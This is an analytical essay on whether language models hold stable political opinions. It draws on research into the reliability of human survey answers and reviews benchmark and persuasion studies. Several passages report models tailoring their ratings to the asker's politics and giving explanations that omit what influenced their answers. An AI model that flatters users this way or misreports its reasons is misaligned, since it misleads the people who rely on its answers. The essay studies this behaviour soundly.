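People's opinions of politicians and parties are more stable than their opinions on policies. In US election panels, which interview the same people repeatedly, ratings of candidates had an average reliability of 0.70 in the 1970s and 0.75 in 1980, compared with 0.49 and 0.61 for policy questions. These estimates use three interviews to separate noise from real change. Similarly, *Plus ça change…* (Converse and Markus, 1979) reports that in a panel from 1956 to 1960, individuals' party identification was highly stable, while their positions on major issues were much less stable.

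The Pew Research Center asked verified Trump voters to rate Donald Trump on a 0–100 feeling thermometer soon after the 2016 election and again in March 2018. The share who felt warmly towards him, meaning a rating above 50, went from 87 to 82 percent, and the share with very warm feelings went from 63 to 62 percent.

These totals could hide many individual changes of opinion, since voters who warmed to Trump would offset those who cooled. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), about six in ten Trump voters had felt warmly towards him in all four of Pew's surveys, and nearly one in five had "soured" on him since he took office. The second figure is close to the 18 percent who didn't feel warmly towards him in March 2018, so it may include people who never did. Either way, a 50 percent retest rate on a policy question is the wrong human benchmark for a model that rates presidents.

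### What carries over to a model

The ten-interview test is impractical with people but easy with a model, because a new conversation contains no memory of the old one. A researcher can pose the same forced choice 1,000 times under each of 50 wordings. If the model picks the president under nearly every wording, the answer behaves like one of Converse's fixed opinions. If it picks her about half the time under every wording, the answer behaves like a coin toss. If it reliably picks her under some wordings and her rival under others, part of the instability comes from the questions, as Achen suspected.

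According to Zaller and Feldman's theory, recent thoughts make some of a person's considerations easier to recall. The text in a language model's context similarly makes some answers more probable. When a model reasons before answering, its considerations are whichever ones it happens to write down.

The retest figures are much harder to compare. The human reliability of 0.70 to 0.75 was calculated across many people who rated the same candidates months or years apart, so it depends on how much those people differ. The median ICC of 0.87 in the workplace audit came from one model at a time playing 30 different employees, with no time passing. Neither figure shows how consistently one respondent rates different politicians. For a fair comparison, researchers could have each person rate the same 20 politicians twice and calculate reliability separately for each person across those politicians.

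The first premise fails for people, but this also does not show that models have opinions. For a model, the survey answer is often the only evidence of an opinion, while for people we have other evidence. A woman who rates a senator 40 one month and 60 the next, for example, may also have voted for him, given money to his campaign and defended him unprompted at dinner.

### Which answers change

The stability of language models' self-reported opinions varies by model and by issue. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 sensitive political issues, using five prompting techniques. Some positions shifted easily, while others stayed the same. Grok-3-mini's positions were the most persistent and Mistral-7B's the least.

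Agreeing on which changes to a prompt are irrelevant is also hard. Alali and colleagues found that on issues involving countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt was in. The language of a question is a clue to who is asking, and people also adjust what they say to their listeners, though a sceptic would call the models' shift a failure because the question was the same.

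Findings are mixed on whether a model's answers change with the language of the question. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reviews one study in which models answered consistently in English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and another that found a strong effect of language but hadn't controlled for wording. Labat and colleagues varied language and wording together and found that the effect of language depended on the question.

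### From unstable answers to no opinion

Even if both premises hold for a particular question, the conclusion doesn't automatically follow. In Grzankowski and colleagues' version, a failure only lowers our confidence that the model has the ability, and only if no other explanation for the failure is equally good. For example, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks, not as separate letters, so the mistake is weak evidence about whether they can count.

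Some unstable political answers can be explained as slips. A small model that always picks option A has trouble with the format, and a reply that stops at 12 tokens was cut off. But this explanation works less well for opinions than for arithmetic, where we can use the right answer to identify the slip. If a model rates a senator 3 under one wording and 5 under another, there is no right answer we can use to determine which rating was a slip, or whether either was.

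A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. The more a model's rating changes between equivalent wordings, the less any single rating shows about its answers elsewhere. Researchers who accept this take roughly three positions on what they are measuring.

### No stable opinion

One position is that language models have no stable opinions to measure. The best evidence for this comes from base models. Labat and colleagues found that surveys couldn't assess these models' political bias at all, because the answers varied too much with the phrasing. Shanahan and colleagues' view that a model has no authentic voice beneath the characters it plays also supports this position, but it doesn't require unstable answers, because a well-defined character can be perfectly consistent.

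If this position were right, answers under one set of wordings wouldn't help predict answers under another. For chatbots, they mostly do. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded a political questionnaire, models' answers to individual statements correlated at 0.92 with their original answers. Chatbots may still have no settled answer to some questions, and researchers have to find out which ones.

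### A stable average

The second position treats each answer as a noisy reading of a steady tendency, much as Achen did for people. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), for example, tested eight open models in 14 languages, with three ways of asking and three levels of quantization (how coarsely the software rounds a model's parameters). Language, the phrasing of the instructions and the format of the answer options each added variation for most models. The study concludes that researchers can still get stable estimates at reasonable cost by averaging over many such configurations. Chen and colleagues' work on parliamentary votes also fits this position, since small models changed many individual votes but still voted most like parties of the left and centre-left.

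If a model's ratings have a single underlying average, two sets of equally reasonable wordings should give about the same result. Suppose ten wordings give an average rating of 3.4 and ten others give 4.0, each with a standard error of 0.14. The standard error of the difference is 0.14 × √2, or 0.20, so the gap of 0.6 is three standard errors and would be strong evidence against a single average. Adding more wordings would then only average two different tendencies together.

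A model's average political score can depend on how much weight the researcher gives each language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that models can have meaningfully different political scores in different languages. If a model scores −3 in English and −5 in French, its average is −4 if both languages count equally, but −3.2 if English gets 90% of the weight. The researcher can calculate either average very precisely, but the model doesn't determine which weights are right.

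An average can also hide large differences between topics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a national survey. Many models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. For such a model, an overall score that stayed moderate across repeated tests would still be a poor guide to its answers on abortion or guns.

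### A response profile

Aldahoul and colleagues hold the third position, that a model has "a family of conditional response distributions" rather than a single underlying ideology. This means that the probabilities of its answers differ for each role, instruction and setting. Researchers should therefore map how the answers vary instead of reducing them to one number. The strongest evidence is Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, in which one sentence about a conservative asker moved all six models from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican answers.

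A profile is testable only if it predicts answers the researcher hasn't collected yet. Otherwise, any result could be called a profile. Here is an invented example with average ratings of a president on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Asker's politics unknown | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Conservative asker | 5.0 | ? |

If the effects of language and asker add up, the missing rating should be about 4.6, which is 3.0 plus the 1.6 points that a conservative asker adds in English. A result near 4.6 would support the map. If the result were 2.9, the researcher would have to measure every combination separately. If predictions kept failing this way, the "profile" would be just a list of past results. The position would also be unnecessary if ratings hardly differed between askers and languages, since one average would be enough.

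The third position best fits the evidence on current chatbots, mainly because their answers depend on who is asking. The second position is a special case of it. A researcher who fixes the language, the asker and the topic can reasonably average over wordings, as long as she doesn't present the result as the model's rating in general.

### What models say and what they do

Even if a model's ratings of a politician were perfectly stable in every context, they could be unrelated to how the model treats her in other tasks, such as summarising her speeches or answering questions about her record.

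A researcher can check whether a model's ratings of politicians match its behaviour towards them by measuring both for a list of politicians and calculating the correlation. Noise in the two measures limits that correlation to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.81 and the measure of behaviour 0.49, the maximum is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A correlation of 0.5 would then be quite good agreement, though it would look mediocre against a maximum of 1.

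Studies comparing answer formats give mixed results. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed with many statements when it had to pick an option but argued against them when it wrote freely. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, a model's multiple-choice stance matched its written reply on only about 60 percent of the posts the researchers kept.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested a more consequential behaviour, persuasion. In a preregistered experiment, voters discussed a policy issue with a model and moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the model had expressed in the earlier tests. But the whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those instructions moved voters by more than 10 points relative to ordinary conversations. Without them, the researchers found no effect, and the confidence interval excluded even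 the smallest effect they had decided beforehand would matter.

The paper's introduction describes this as evidence that the measured patterns "translate into persuasive influence", which overstates the result. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people when someone instructs it to. In ordinary conversations, where a hidden lean would worry people most, the model's measured position didn't predict any influence.

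The positions can still matter. A model that decides which posts to remove can have a political effect without persuading anyone, although Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a model's ideology matters only if it affects the people who talk to the model. *Navigating the digital spectrum* looked at this kind of work and found that giving a model a political role could change both how readily it applied a label and how well it performed on sensitive classification tasks. The same instruction can therefore change a model's scores on political tests and its practical decisions. Companies mostly use models without a political role, so it would be more useful to know whether models that score further left without one also classify differently.

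### PoliticsBench

*PoliticsBench* tries to get closer to behaviour by putting models in situations where they have to make choices. Its 20 scenarios cover topics such as unions, free healthcare and politics in primary schools. In one scenario, the model imagines that its daughter captains a team affected by a rule about gender and sport. She thinks the situation is unfair but is afraid to say so, and asks for advice. Each scenario has four stages, which introduce a conflict, set two loyalties against each other, add pressure such as a deadline, and finally ask what the model sacrificed.

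Three models judged each response, and one of them, Claude, was also one of the eight tested. The judges scored each response on ten values, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and rated how firmly the model committed to a stance, from 0 (none) to 5 (a strong stance and a commitment to act). Average commitment was 3.08 when the researchers asked about the issue directly and 4.47 during the scenarios, with a peak of 4.75 at the third stage. The models' overall political lean barely moved between the first and last stages.

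Part of the increase comes from the request itself, because the third stage asks the model for its "non-negotiables" and a model that follows instructions will name some. The increase does not by itself show that direct questions make models look more detached than they are. The scenarios also made the results more sensitive to wording. By the later stages, the scores for individual values varied more between paraphrases of the same scenario, by about 1.1 points on average on a 20-point scale.

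The averages also hide some inconsistency. Grok scored −7.8 overall on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), but its scores across the 20 scenarios had a standard deviation of 30.8, compared with 8.1 for the GPT model. Its mild average came from strong positions in both directions, like those that Aldahoul and colleagues describe. The judges gave a deliberately balanced response an average of 15.5, so zero is not neutral on this scale. The other seven models averaged between 25 and 39, which is still to the left of that response, but by less than their scores suggest.

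Even these decisions are only text about an imagined daughter or workplace. *PoliticsBench* provides evidence of how models respond to several kinds of prompt, but a model might handle a real request to draft a school policy differently.

### Models' reports about themselves

Researchers could also ask a model whether it favours the president. This helps only if the model's description of itself is accurate, and a sensible answer isn't enough to show that it is.

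After each scenario, *PoliticsBench* tells the model that the role play is over, shows it everything it wrote, and asks which values it demonstrated. This tests reading comprehension as much as self-knowledge, since anyone with the same transcript could answer. A better test would ask the model to predict the average rating it will give each of 50 politicians in new conversations. If its predictions are off by 0.3 points on average, and those of a different model that has seen the same sample of past answers are too, the first model's accuracy doesn't show that it has special access to itself. If the second model is off by 0.6, the first may have information about itself that its past answers don't contain.

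Explanations need a similar check. If a model tells most people it rates the president 3.4 but tells conservatives 5.0, and explains both ratings by her economic record, it has left out the person's politics, which clearly affected the answer. People also leave out things that influenced their answers, which is one reason to be cautious about the remarks Zaller and Feldman collected after each answer.

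Claims about inner states are harder still to verify. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the objection that a model trained on human descriptions of experience would produce such descriptions whether or not it experienced anything. They take this objection seriously for consciousness but find it less convincing as an argument against beliefs, because a model might acquire beliefs while learning to predict text, just as it might learn to do arithmetic.

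The same objection applies to the many chatbots that say they have no political opinions. A company can train a model to write that sentence or put it in the system prompt, so it is no better as evidence about what is inside the model than a rating of 6 out of 7.

### What different uses require

Many useful studies don't depend on whether the model believes its answers. A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot describes one candidate more favourably than another needs answers that are reliable under the conditions in which voters use it. Instability can even be the main finding. A chatbot that praises the president to her supporters and criticises her to her opponents has no single rating of her, but the regulator would want to know about that difference.

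A company that plans to use a model to screen posts or summarise news also needs evidence that the model's ratings predict how it does that job. If the company can test the model on the job directly, it should, and it will then have little need for the ratings.

A researcher who claims that a model believes the president is a good leader also has to say what counts as a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues describe widely differing accounts. A very demanding one requires beliefs to involve discomfort when the evidence goes against them, which no rating can establish, as the dispute over GPT-4o and dissonance showed. A very permissive one might include anything that can make simple assertions, even a basic chatbot. Grzankowski and colleagues favour a middle position that allows talk of beliefs and desires under some conditions and is much more careful about consciousness.

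One reason to describe a system in mental terms is that doing so can predict what it will do next, which "it predicts the next token" usually can't. Researchers can therefore test whether such a description is useful by checking its predictions. "The model favours the president" is useful if it correctly predicts the model's ratings of her under new wordings, its summaries of her speeches and its answers to her critics. If a model gives her a 6 when a supporter asks and a 2 when an opponent does, a tendency to agree with whoever is asking would predict its answers much better than an opinion about the president would.
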